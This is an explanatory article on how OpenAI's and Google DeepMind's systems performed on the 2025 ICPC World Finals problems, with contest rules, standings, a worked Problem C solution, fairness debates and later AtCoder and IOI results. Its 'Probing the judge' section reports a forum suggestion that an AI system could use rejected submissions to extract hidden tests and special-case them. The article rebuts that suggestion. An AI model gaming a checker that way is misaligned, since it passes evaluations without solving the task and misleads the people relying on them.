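# OpenAI and Google DeepMind results at the 2025 ICPC World Finals

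## What is the ICPC World Finals, and how are teams ranked?

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a yearly competition in which teams of university students write programs to solve algorithmic problems within a time limit. It grew out of a contest that a computer science honour society held in 1970, and has had a championship round, the World Finals, since 1977. At the 2025 World Finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, 139 teams competed on 4 September to solve twelve problems.

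AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the same twelve problems as the student teams. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, the best student team solved eleven, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from Google DeepMind (2025), solved ten. Both companies used reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses to produce its answers, as distinct from the computing power used to train it.

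### Who competes

A World Finals team consists of three students from the same university, and each university may send only one team. Under ICPC's rules for Baku, teams qualified through regional contests, normally held between September and March. The same three students had to compete in the finals, with no reserves allowed. Students who had competed in two World Finals could not compete in a third.

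For the season after the Baku finals, ICPC counted 60,948 students on 35,480 teams, from 3,148 institutions in 103 countries. The finals have room for about 140 universities, or roughly one institution in 22.

The contest lasts five hours, and each team of three shares one computer. While one student types, the other two have to work on paper or wait. Students may write in C, C++, Java, Kotlin or Python. They may not bring their own computers, calculators or software, but each team has three copies of a reference document and can consult some online reference material from the organisers. Contestants may talk only to their teammates and designated officials, so coaches cannot help. Arizona State University's *ASU's ICPC team closes World Finals with Highest Honors* reports that the university's coach spent the contest pacing outside the hall.

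### What an algorithmic problem asks for

An algorithmic problem statement describes a task, the input format and the required output format. A team has to write a program that gives the right answer for every input the statement permits, within a time limit. The team therefore needs a general method that runs fast enough.

Problem L at Baku, "Walking on Sunshine", is a fair example because it was one of the two easiest in the set, and 138 of the 139 teams solved it. The online archive *ICPC 2025* has the statement and a worked solution. A walker has to get from the contest hall to the awards ceremony while the sun is in the south. The sun is in the walker's eyes whenever they move even partly south, except inside rectangular patches of shade. The program receives the two locations and the corners of up to 100,000 patches, and must print the smallest distance the walker has to cover with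 the sun in their eyes.

Steps east, west and north add nothing to the answer, so the walker can always sidestep into a patch before going south through it, however far east or west it lies. The answer is therefore the total southward drop in height on the map, minus every part of that drop for which some patch offers shade. In the first sample in the statement, the walker starts at height 7 and finishes at height 1, a drop of 6. One patch runs from height 6 to 9 and another from 3 to 5, so they shade 1 and 2 units of the drop, and the answer is 3.

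A team can have this idea and still write a faulty program. Two patches may stand side by side at the same height, and a program that just adds up the shade will count the overlap twice. For a drop from height 10 to height 0 with two patches that both run from height 3 to 5, the right answer is 8, but the faulty program prints 6. A program with only this fault would pass all six samples in the problem statement, since none has an overlap that affects the answer.

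A program can also fail by being too slow. With 100,000 patches, checking every pair takes about five billion comparisons, which is likely to exceed the problem's two-second limit. Sorting the patches by height and then merging them in a single pass takes about two million steps.

### Accepted or rejected

When a team thinks its program works, it submits the program to the judges. ICPC calls each submission a "run". The judging software tests the program on inputs that the team cannot see. For the Baku problems, the time limit applied to each test separately, and a program could use at most 2 gigabytes of memory (ICPC, 2025).

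The judges accept a submission only if it passes every test. The format has no partial score, as UMich Programming Team's *A Typical ICPC Styled Contest* explains, so a program that passes 99 of 100 tests scores the same as an empty file. The rule is harsh, but it follows from the task, because a solution must work on every permitted input and one failed test proves that the program doesn't.

Teams learn very little from a rejection. The verdict is one of four labels:

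- compilation error: the code does not translate into a runnable program
- run-time error: the program crashes
- time-limit exceeded: the program is too slow, or never stops
- wrong answer: the program finishes but its output is incorrect

Teams see the label but not the test that caused the failure. A team whose Problem L program counted overlapping patches of shade twice would see only "wrong answer" and have to find the error by rereading the code or inventing test cases, while still needing the computer for its other problems. Teams can ask for a clarification if they believe a problem statement is ambiguous or mistaken, and the judges will issue one if they agree.

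The judges also rejected more than half of all submissions. On the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), the 139 teams made 1,877 submissions and the judges accepted 887, or 47 per cent.

### Problems first, then penalty time

ICPC ranks teams first by the number of problems they solve. All problems count equally, a rule that ICPC's *Judging Notes NAC2024* states for its North American championship. Problem L, which 138 teams solved, therefore counted as much as Problem G, which two teams solved.

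Among teams that solve the same number of problems, the one with the lowest total penalty time ranks highest. Each solved problem adds the number of minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 for every earlier rejected submission on that problem. Compilation errors carry no penalty. Because the count starts with the contest, a problem solved in the fourth hour adds more than 180 minutes even if the team spent only ten minutes on it. Teams therefore have good reason to find and solve the easy problems first.

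St. Petersburg State University won the World Finals in Baku, solving eleven problems. The table shows its record and how many teams solved each problem.

| Problem | Teams that solved it | St. Petersburg: minute accepted | Earlier rejections | Minutes counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, Askew Reasoning | 45 | 255 | 1 | 275 |
| B, Blackboard Game | 8 | 53 | 1 | 73 |
| C, Bride of Pipe Stream | 0 | not solved | | |
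| D, Buggy Rover | 138 | 37 | 0 | 37 |
| E, Delivery | 20 | 150 | 2 | 190 |
| F, Herding Cats | 135 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| G, Lava Moat | 2 | 298 | 2 | 338 |
| H, Score Values | 66 | 195 | 1 | 215 |
| I, Slot Machine | 135 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| J, Stacking Cups | 128 | 81 | 1 | 101 |
| K, Treasure Map | 72 | 128 | 2 | 168 |
| L, Walking on Sunshine | 138 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | | 1,278 | 10 | 1,478 |

The acceptance times add up to 1,278 minutes. Ten rejected submissions at 20 minutes each add 200, which gives the official total of 1,478.

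Rejected submissions add to a team's penalty time only if the team eventually solves the problem. ETH Zürich made 13 submissions on Problem B and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign made 16 on Problem G. Neither team solved its problem, so they lost working time but received no penalty for these attempts. The University of Jordan solved Problem D at minute 293 on its eighth submission, which added 433 minutes to its penalty time.

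### The 2025 standings

In 2025 the first four teams received gold medals, the next four silver and the four after those bronze. These were the gold medallists:

| Place | Team | Solved | Sum of acceptance times | Penalised rejections | Penalty time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,278 | 10 | 1,478 |
| 2 | University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,096 | 1 | 1,116 |
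| 3 | Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,285 | 7 | 1,425 |
| 4 | Tsinghua University | 9 | 785 | 4 | 865 |

St. Petersburg won despite having the highest penalty time of the four, because penalty time only separates teams that solved the same number of problems. NEERC, a regional ICPC organisation, lists the team's members as Leonid Danilevich, Maksim Turevskii and Fedor Ushakov. Their solution to Problem G was accepted two minutes before the end. Without it, St. Petersburg would have finished with ten problems and 1,140 penalty minutes, 24 minutes behind Tokyo. Few people in the hall could have followed this as it happened, because the organisers had frozen the scoreboard for the last hour, as they traditionally do.

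Fourteen teams, from Tsinghua in fourth place to Arizona State in seventeenth, solved nine problems each, so penalty time determined their order. Twelve of them solved the same nine problems. Tsinghua beat Peking University to the last gold medal by 22 minutes, and two more rejected submissions on problems it eventually solved would have dropped it to silver. Saratov State University beat the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to the last bronze by eight minutes, less than half the penalty for a single rejected submission.

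These standings also determine what "gold-medal level" means for a system that did not compete as a team. To place among the top four in Baku, it would have had to solve at least ten problems, with any penalty time, or nine problems with a penalty time under 865 minutes.

No student team solved Problem C, one of the twelve in the contest. The problem, *Bride of Pipe Stream*, concerns a network of stations that split a flow among reservoirs, and the answer has to be correct to within a millionth. Only four teams, including Beijing Jiaotong and Tsinghua, attempted it, once each. Problem G drew 31 attempts, but only St. Petersburg and the National University of Singapore solved it.

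### The perfect score of 2015

No team in Baku solved all twelve problems, and some press coverage of the AI results treated a full score as a first for the contest. AiNews' *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* calls solving the whole set "a feat no human team has ever accomplished". That is wrong, because at least one human team has solved every problem at another World Finals.

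At the 2015 World Finals in Marrakesh, a student team from ITMO University solved all 13 problems within the five hours, in a field of 128 teams. ITMO is in St. Petersburg, like the 2025 champion, but is a different institution. ITMO announced the result as the first complete score in the championship's history, and *St. Petersburg National Research University ITMO Wins 2015 ACM-ICPC World Finals*, in Communications of the ACM, confirms both the number of problems and that the score was a first. The magazine belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society under whose name the contest ran at the time.

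Full scores are nonetheless rare, and their frequency depends on the problems as well as the teams. The judges write a new set each year, and its size and difficulty vary. The 2016 champions solved 11 of 13 problems, and ITMO won again in 2017 with 10 of 12 (ICPC, 2017). The complete scores in Marrakesh (13 of 13) and Baku (12 of 12) were on different problems, so the counts alone cannot show which was harder to achieve.

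The 2015 team consisted of Gennadii Korotkevich, Artem Vasilyev and Boris Minaev. Minaev, whose name also appears as Borys Minaiev, later became a researcher at OpenAI.

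## What did the two AI systems do in Baku?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results on 17 September 2025, thirteen days after the contest. jonathanirvings, a user of the competitive-programming site Codeforces, noted that their posts on X appeared five minutes apart. Both companies also published their systems' solutions. Much less is public about how the systems produced those programs, and nearly all of it comes from the companies' own researchers. ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were complete and accepted, but Lin and Cheng (2025) acknowledge in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that ICPC's review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model.

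### OpenAI's run

OpenAI used two models: GPT-5, which was already available to ChatGPT users, and an experimental reasoning model that the company had not released. Willison (2025), a software developer's weblog post, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad and Ahmed El-Kishky on how the models worked together. VentureBeat quotes more of the company's announcement. The run went as follows:

1. The system received the twelve problems in the same PDF form as the students, with the same five hours to solve them.
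2. GPT-5 and the experimental model both wrote candidate programs.
3. The models could compile and test their programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. They had no internet access.
4. The experimental model chose which candidates to submit.
5. The chosen programs went to the Local Judge, the ICPC judging system, during the students' contest.

The judge accepted the system's first submission on eleven problems and its ninth on the remaining one, rejecting eight of 20 submissions in all. Under the contest's rules, the rejections would have added 160 minutes to the system's penalty time. It would still have placed first, since no student team solved twelve problems.

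GPT-5 wrote the accepted programs for eleven problems, and the experimental model wrote the last one. VentureBeat wrongly credits GPT-5 with the whole perfect score. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports the split correctly.

Accounts of the last problem also differ, but they can both be true. El-Kishky told an interviewer that the experimental model solved it on its second attempt (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*). Rohaninejad's figure of nine counts the whole system's submissions. For example, the system may have submitted seven failed programs by GPT-5 and then two by the experimental model. OpenAI's statements do not give the sequence.

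They also do not say how many candidate programs the models wrote for each problem. Romero (2025), in *A Tandem of GPT-5 And [Mystery Model] Has Beaten the Best Human Coders*, noted this gap and suggested that the experimental model supplied most of the intelligence while GPT-5 produced guesses by brute force. The number matters because writing more programs raises the chance that at least one is correct but does not show which one. If, for illustration, each candidate independently had a one-in-ten chance of being correct, a batch of 50 would contain at least one correct program 99.5 per cent of the time, but a program picked from it at random would still be wrong nine times in ten. Eleven correct first submissions therefore mean that GPT-5 was usually right, or that the experimental model was very good at recognising correct programs, or some of both. The Decoder leans towards crediting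 GPT-5, which it says handled most of the workload.

The sandbox could have helped a great deal with the choice. Competitive programmers often "stress-test" a fast program by running it and a slow but simple one on thousands of small random inputs and comparing their outputs. This would expose the faulty program for Problem L that counts overlapping shade twice. A participant in the Codeforces discussion asked whether the AI systems had tested their programs this way, but OpenAI confirmed only that its models could run code.

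Rohaninejad said that OpenAI had not trained any of the models specifically for the ICPC and that the system had no "bespoke test-time harness", meaning special software around the models to steer their work or sift their answers. According to The Decoder, the same models had already reached gold-medal level that summer at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming contest for individual school students. Those results support the description of them as general-purpose models, but neither the results nor OpenAI's statement rules out that the models had trained on contest problems.

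Some Codeforces users were suspicious of the order in which OpenAI's system solved the problems. One objected that it had apparently finished the very hard Problem C before Problem L, which nearly every student team solved within the first hour. Another replied that OpenAI could have run a separate copy of the system on each of the twelve problems at once. That would explain the odd order and the closely spaced submissions, but OpenAI has not said that it ran the system this way.

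According to Crouse's interview, OpenAI sent a small team to Baku and held a dry run a week before the contest. El-Kishky described "long nights" of checking that everything worked. He said that GPT-5 was faster, while the experimental model was more powerful. OpenAI did not plan to release the experimental model but expected to use the research behind it elsewhere.

### Google's run

Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which worked remotely and started ten minutes after the students. Lin and Cheng describe several agents, or copies of the model, that each propose a solution to a problem and use a terminal to run code and tests. The agents then revise their solutions in light of all the attempts. OpenAI described a choice among finished candidate solutions, but no such exchange between its two models.

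Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. St. Petersburg State University, the eventual champion, had solved four problems after 45 minutes and eight after three hours. In the remaining two hours, the university's team solved three more and Gemini solved none.

Lin and Cheng give Gemini's penalty time as 677 minutes. That would have placed it second, behind St. Petersburg, which solved eleven problems, and ahead of the University of Tokyo, which solved ten with a penalty time of 1,116 minutes. They do not say whether the clock started when the students did or when Gemini did, but Gemini would have placed second either way, because ten extra minutes for each of its ten problems would bring its total to only 777.

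Gemini solved ten problems and made 17 submissions, according to a participant in the Codeforces discussion. If all seven rejected submissions were on problems that Gemini eventually solved, they account for 140 of the 677 minutes, at 20 minutes each. The acceptance times would then total 537 minutes, or about 54 minutes per problem on average, compared with 110 for Tokyo.

Google was more open than OpenAI about training on this kind of work. Lin and Cheng say the company used reinforcement learning on tasks that included some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

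Lin and Cheng also report that, in internal tests, a similar version of Gemini reached gold-medal level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals problems, performing as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers. The announcement doesn't include the scores, submission counts or test conditions. Both problem sets were already public, so the problems or their solutions may have been in the model's training data. The Baku result is much stronger evidence because the problems were new and ICPC confirmed the solutions.

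### The hardest problems

Google published solutions to every problem except B (Blackboard Game) and G (Lava Moat). Student teams solved both, which fits Lin and Cheng's remark that the best human and AI solutions together would have covered all twelve problems.

A later model failed on the same two problems. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from that December by the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes results for its model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on the Baku problems. The model solved the other ten in 14 submissions, needing only one for Problem C. DeepSeek says it did no training aimed at the contest, but by December the problems and several sets of solutions had been public for months.

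| Problem | Student teams that solved it | OpenAI | Gemini | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, Blackboard Game | 8 of 139 | solved | not solved | not solved |
| C, Bride of Pipe Stream | 0 of 139 | solved | solved | solved |
| G, Lava Moat | 2 of 139 | solved | not solved | not solved |

In its announcement, OpenAI describes the problem that took nine submissions only as the hardest, and press accounts repeat this. Going by the students' results, it could be C or G. One Codeforces user understood OpenAI to be claiming that GPT-5 had solved Problem C. If that is right, the problem cannot be C, because the experimental model, not GPT-5, solved the one that took nine submissions. G is then the most likely, because no student team solved it before minute 270 and both Gemini and DeepSeek's model failed on it. B is possible but less likely.

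Problems that are hard for students are evidently not always hard for these systems, as El-Kishky also said in his interview. Gemini solved Problem C, which no student team solved, within its first half hour. It did not solve Problem B, which St. Petersburg solved after 53 minutes and Brigham Young University, which finished 63rd, solved later. One possible reason is that the known solution to C combines several standard techniques that rarely appear together. A model that has learned all of them from textbooks and past contests may find the combination sooner than a team with one computer and eleven other problems to solve.

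### How Gemini solved Problem C

In Problem C, a factory pours liquid into the first station of a network. Each station has one or more outgoing ducts, and the contestant's program can split the station's inflow among them in any proportions. Each duct then delivers fixed percentages of its contents to lower stations or reservoirs, and some of the liquid may leak away. The program must maximise the smallest inflow to any reservoir. The statement in *ICPC 2025* allows up to 10,000 stations, 20,000 ducts and three reservoirs, with a limit of 12 seconds for each test.

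There are infinitely many ways to set the splits, and a program cannot choose them one station at a time, because the best split at one station depends on which reservoir the other stations leave short. The problem is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with general solution methods. But a contestant would have to write the solver, and a textbook version would have to update a table of about 200 million numbers at every step.

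Lin and Cheng outline Gemini's method, which turns the problem into an easier one. *ICPC 2025* has a worked solution using the same method, with a proof. Each reservoir gets a non-negative weight, which Lin and Cheng call a "priority value", and the weights add up to 1. Multiplying each reservoir's inflow by its weight and adding the results gives a weighted total.

This total is an average of the inflows, so it is never less than the smallest of them. That holds for the best possible splits too, whatever the weights. The largest weighted total that any splits can achieve is therefore at least as large as the answer to the original problem. In other words, every choice of weights gives an upper limit on the answer. By the minimax theorem, the lowest of these limits is exactly the answer:

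maximum over splits of (smallest inflow) = minimum over weights of (maximum over splits of (weighted total))

The theorem applies because the possible combinations of inflows form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two possible combinations is also possible. If z is the answer, no possible combination gives every reservoir more than z. The combinations that would do so also form a convex set, so a straight line (or a plane, with three reservoirs) separates them from the possible ones. The slope of the line gives weights for which no possible weighted total exceeds z.

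In a made-up example that illustrates both sides of the equation, a single station has two ducts. The first delivers all its liquid to reservoir 1, and the second delivers half its liquid to reservoir 2 and loses the rest. If a share x of the station's liquid enters the first duct, reservoir 1 receives x and reservoir 2 receives (1−x)/2. The smaller inflow is largest when the two are equal, at x = 1/3, and each reservoir receives 1/3 of the liquid.

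If reservoir 1 has weight w and reservoir 2 has weight 1−w, sending all the liquid to reservoir 1 makes the weighted total w, and sending it all towards reservoir 2 makes it (1−w)/2. Any split between the ducts gives a total between these two, so the largest possible total is the greater of them. This maximum is lowest when the two are equal, at w = 1/3, where it is again 1/3.

In a larger network, the program finds the largest weighted total for given weights by dynamic programming, which solves a problem by working up from smaller parts, in this case the stations. A station's value is the largest weighted total that one unit of liquid arriving there can produce. To find a duct's value, the program multiplies the fraction delivered to each destination by that destination's value and adds the results. A reservoir's value is its weight.

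The weighted total is a sum of contributions, so it is best to send all of a station's liquid down its most valuable duct, and the station's value equals that duct's value. Liquid flows only to higher-numbered stations or to reservoirs, so the program can work back from the last station to station 1 and always have the values it needs. The value of station 1 is the upper limit for the chosen weights.

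One sample in the problem statement, useful as a check, has a single station with three ducts. One delivers 50 per cent to reservoir 1, another delivers 50 per cent to reservoir 2, and a shared duct delivers 40 per cent to reservoir 1 and 60 per cent to reservoir 2. With weight w on reservoir 1, their values are 0.5w, 0.5(1−w) and 0.6−0.2w. The largest of these is smallest at w = 6/7, where the shared duct and the duct to reservoir 1 both have the value 3/7, or 42.857 per cent, the answer given in the statement.

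The remaining step is to find the best weights. For any fixed set of splits, the weighted total changes linearly with the weights. The upper limit is the highest of these totals at each point, so its graph is shaped like a bowl, and a search can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest.

Ternary search finds the bottom of such a bowl by measuring its height one third and two thirds of the way along the range. The bottom cannot lie beyond the higher point, so the search discards the third of the range on that side and repeats. In the toy case, the weights 1/3 and 2/3 give limits of 1/3 and 2/3, so the search drops all weights above 2/3. It then tries 2/9 and 4/9, which give about 0.39 and 0.44, and drops everything above 4/9. Further rounds narrow the range toward 1/3.

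With two reservoirs, one search is enough, because the weights add up to 1 and one determines the other. With three, Gemini nested one search inside another. The outer search tries values for one weight, and for each value an inner search finds the best way to divide the remainder between the other two. The lowest limits found by the inner search also form a bowl, so the outer search works the same way.

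A rough count suggests that this is fast enough. Fifty steps of ternary search shrink the range to less than two billionths of its original width, and each step needs two measurements, so nesting two searches takes about 10,000 runs of the dynamic program. Each run handles at most 200,000 duct outputs. A C++ program can plausibly finish the total of around two billion simple operations in 12 seconds. The worked solution in *ICPC 2025* instead uses golden-section search, a variant that places its measurements so that each step can reuse one from the previous step.

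## Did the AI systems compete on equal terms with the students?

The AI systems competed on only partly equal terms with the students. Both had the same twelve problems and five hours, but neither was limited to a single computer, as each three-person student team was. Neither company has disclosed how much computing power it used or what its run cost.

| Condition | Students | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
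| Problems | twelve | the same twelve, in the same PDF | the same twelve |
| Time limit | five hours | five hours | five hours |
| Start | all together | exact time not disclosed | ten minutes after the students |
| Location | contest hall in Baku | staff in Baku, location of the computers not disclosed | remote |
| Hardware | one workstation per team | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Parallel work | three people, one keyboard | two models, number of copies not disclosed | several agents per problem, number not disclosed |
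| Running code | on the shared workstation | in a sandbox | in terminals |
| Internet | only the organisers' reference material | none | not disclosed |
| Rejected submissions | 20 minutes each on solved problems | reportedly no penalty | unclear whether the published time includes them |
| Judging | ICPC's judges | ICPC's Local Judge | ICPC confirmed the accepted programs |
| Computing power and cost | one workstation | not disclosed | not disclosed |

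*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how elite programmers practise with AI, describes the students' finals as in-person, proctored and closed to AI. The rules don't mention AI, but they effectively exclude it by barring personal devices and outside help. Each team may use a reference document of up to 25 pages, according to an ICPC rules page.

The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that its system competed under the same conditions as the students. Romero's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes a more specific version of the claim, which lists "identical hidden test cases, time limits, memory constraints". These limits apply when the judge runs a finished program. The biggest difference in conditions was in the computers contestants used to write their programs, which these limits do not restrict.

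### What the organisers certified

Participants in jonathanirvings's Codeforces discussion quote an ICPC page about OpenAI's entry. According to these quotations, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems "under ICPC oversight", using a "special AI test environment" added to the Local Judge, and the OpenAI team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". One participant found this suspicious and thought OpenAI had secured a better starting position than Google, whose run was closer to a mirror of the real contest.

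The quoted words do not specify which restrictions OpenAI was exempt from. The news site Gigazine reports that OpenAI's system faced no penalties for rejected submissions, which would be one such exemption.

ICPC's review of Google's entry covered only the solutions, and the same probably holds for OpenAI. Such a review can establish that a program is correct, but not what produced it or what resources were used. ICPC's page confirms the score and some form of oversight, and VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition* reports that ICPC supervised both entries, but this doesn't amount to inspecting the models or checking the hardware. Rohaninejad's account of the run, as Willison quotes it, has no disclaimer like Google's, but it doesn't mention an audit either.

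Neither system won a medal. Bill Poucher, ICPC's executive director, referred to "gold-level results" in a statement that Lin and Cheng quote, but the official scoreboard lists only the 139 student teams.

### Would different rules have changed the ranking?

OpenAI's system would still have come first under a much harsher penalty rule. If only first submissions had counted, it would have been credited with eleven problems. According to the ICPC scoreboard, the best student team would have been the University of Tokyo with nine, and St. Petersburg State University would have had four.

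Google's second place appears to hold even if Gemini's 677 minutes leave out both its late start (100 minutes over ten problems) and its rejected submissions (at most 140 minutes). Adding both gives 677 + 100 + 140 = 917 minutes, still well below Tokyo's 1,116. The 140-minute figure depends on a count of 17 submissions given by a participant in the Codeforces discussion, who cites posts on X.

Only a large error in the forum figure of seven rejections would change this. Even with the late start added, Gemini would have fallen behind Tokyo only with 17 or more rejections on the problems it solved.

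The figure of 917 minutes is probably also too high. Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes (Problem C within 30) and two more within three hours, so the times on its own clock add up to at most 7 × 45 + 30 + 2 × 180 = 705 minutes. If the 677 minutes included neither penalties nor the late start, Gemini must have solved nearly every problem close to the latest time the announcement allows.

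Penalty time is a poor way to compare Gemini with Tokyo, because it strongly rewards parallel work. Suppose ten problems each take 20 minutes at a computer. A team with one computer finishes them at minutes 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200, which add up to 1,100 minutes. A team with ten computers could finish them all at minute 20, for a total of 200 minutes. Gemini's agents could work on several problems at once, so its lead over Tokyo may owe more to parallel work than to faster thinking. The claim that Gemini performed at gold-medal level is more secure, since it does not depend on penalty time.

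### Computing power

Some critics consider the comparison unfair because the companies could use as much computing power as they liked. In the Hacker News forum discussion *DeepMind and OpenAI Win Gold at ICPC, OpenAI AKs*, the user jaggs accused them of "cranking up the compute beyond reasonable levels" for publicity. Others replied that prices fall quickly, so this much computing power will soon be ordinary. The contest limits time but not effort, and both systems kept to the five-hour limit.

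OpenAI and Google have not published figures showing how much computing power contributed to their results in Baku. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured its effect for Nvidia's models on the same problems, which they had kept out of the models' training data. When the larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, wrote one program per problem, it solved 57 per cent of the set on average, or about seven problems. With up to 200 candidate programs per problem and ten submissions, it solved an average of 9.0. A second round, in which the model could learn from the judge's verdicts, raised the average to 9.6, and three further rounds added nothing.

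Extra computing power therefore helped this model solve two or three more problems, a large advantage in a contest where one problem separated first place from second. But its score stopped rising well short of twelve, so a perfect score also requires a model capable of solving the hardest problems.

A related complaint is that a model stores far more information than a 25-page document can hold. This is true, but finalists also draw on years of practice with old problems, and the problems in Baku were new to both the models and the students.

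### Probing the judge

One Codeforces user suggested that a system with unlimited submissions could use the judge to extract the hidden tests. It would submit programs designed to fail in ways that reveal what a test contains, then write code to handle that test specially. The user believed that ICPC's verdicts include the number of the first failed test, which would make this easier.

Another participant answered that they don't, and that OpenAI's system had passed on its first submission for eleven problems. The remaining problem had eight rejections. A program that compiles can fail in three ways, so eight rejections can distinguish at most 3⁸ = 6,561 possibilities, which is far too little information to reconstruct large test files. Nine submissions are not unusual for students either. The team from Tokuyama College in Japan, for example, solved Problem H on its ninth.

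### Human help

Human help is harder to rule out. The Hacker News user birktj complained that ICPC had set up a separate track for AI without publishing clear terms or requiring the companies to disclose their methods. birktj did not really think that anyone had intervened, but wrote that outsiders could not be sure without this information. Codeforces readers disagreed about what the announcements implied. One took Google's entry to be a team of people using Gemini and OpenAI's to be fully automatic, and another concluded the opposite.

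Rohaninejad, however, said explicitly that the reasoning system itself chose which answers to submit. His statement comes from OpenAI, and no independent observer has published an account of either run. The best indirect evidence against human help is that other developers' models have since solved most of the same problems.

### Failed attempts with public GPT-5

OpenAI had credited GPT-5 with solving most of the problems, so the Hacker News user JohnKemeny gave the public version Problem A, which 45 student teams had solved, and asked for only the code. After 7 minutes and 53 seconds, GPT-5 returned a placeholder with a message that it had no solution.

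Other users asked whether JohnKemeny had selected the "thinking" version. The setting was "Auto", which lets the software decide how much reasoning a question needs. One user blamed the choice of prompt and settings, while another objected that OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as able to make that choice itself. Both have a point, but a single attempt is weak evidence about a system that made several attempts at each problem, ran its code and used a second model to choose among the results. The attempt does show that the score in Baku was a poor guide to what a customer would get from one question.

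Later models have come closer to reproducing the results with a simple setup. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes a test of ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro on five ICPC contests from late 2025, including the World Finals. The model received only the problem statement and an instruction to write C++, with no tools and up to eight independent attempts per problem. It solved 73 per cent of the problems across the five contests, and the card rates its result in each as gold-medal level. The problems were already public by then, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

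### Problems that suit AI

One Codeforces user accepted that the result was real but attributed it to the "AI-friendly" flavour of ICPC problems. The user pointed out that five students had beaten OpenAI's system at the IOI that summer, and that one human had beaten it at a contest run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In 2026, AI systems outscored every human at both events.

### AtCoder, July 2026

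The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring together twelve of the world's best competitive programmers, who compete as individuals. The algorithm division has problems with exact solutions, like those of the ICPC. In the heuristic division, contestants try to find the best solution they can to an open-ended task. In 2025 OpenAI's system entered only the heuristic division and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho.

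In 2026 OpenAI's system won both the algorithm and heuristic divisions at AtCoder. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. No human solved Problems C or E. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers picked a heuristic task meant to favour humans. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score.

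Two hours into the seven-hour algorithm contest, the system had failed several times on Problems D and E, which Psyho considered unusually hard even for AtCoder. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Psyho concluded that such systems, which used to either find a solution quickly or make no progress, can now solve problems that take them longer.

This result answers the objection about "AI-friendly" problems fairly well, since AtCoder's problems are known for needing a lot of thought and relatively little code. The conditions were again unequal. The system had no internet access, but it used a small harness, or supporting program, to apply more computing power, and OpenAI sponsored the event. The result is also weak evidence about the system in Baku, since Borys Minaiev, the former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's systems could not have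 solved most of these problems.

### IOI, August 2026

Nvidia's run at the 2026 IOI in Tashkent is much better documented. The contest has two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, divided among subtasks, so a program that handles only the easier cases still earns some points. Contestants may submit up to 50 times per problem, at most once a minute.

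Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the contest, before the problems were public, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) reports the same score for Xu.

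The system combined a specially trained version of Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC with a method called GenCorrect, which spends the 50 submissions in five rounds of ten. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 200 candidate programs for the problem, and the system discards those that do not compile.
2. The system picks ten candidates that differ from one another. It repeatedly looks for the program least like those it has already picked, because ten near-copies would probably fail in the same way.
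3. It submits the ten and receives their scores on each subtask.
4. It updates the best score so far on each subtask and shows the model these scores with three earlier programs, chosen to keep what already works and to fill the gaps.

For a subtask t, the record after round r is:

best score after round r = maximum of (best score after round r−1, highest score on t in round r)

The total is the sum of these records. For example, if one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and none on the second, and another earns none on the first and 70 on the second, the total is 100.

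In the last round, the model instead wrote 1,000 candidates, along with programs to generate test inputs. The system ran every candidate on 100 of these inputs, ranked the candidates with a scoring script the model had also written, and submitted the top ten. In all, the model could write 1,800 programs for each problem to make 50 submissions.

The team accepted a weaker model in exchange for speed. Storing the model's numbers less precisely, along with other changes, made it produce text 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent of the available points. The faster model could make more attempts within the fixed time limit and, with a good way to choose among them, the extra attempts more than made up for the lost accuracy.

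The run used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, while Xu had one computer. If all the processors had run for the full ten hours, they would have used 7,600 processor-hours, which would cost $38,000 at an assumed rental price of $5 per processor-hour. Ficek and colleagues say that this was not an equal-resource comparison, and that their run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

They also repeated the test five times after the contest, using the standard method without the enlarged last round. The runs averaged 521.72, again above Xu's score, but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest would have finished just behind Xu.

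## Which forecasts did the results settle?

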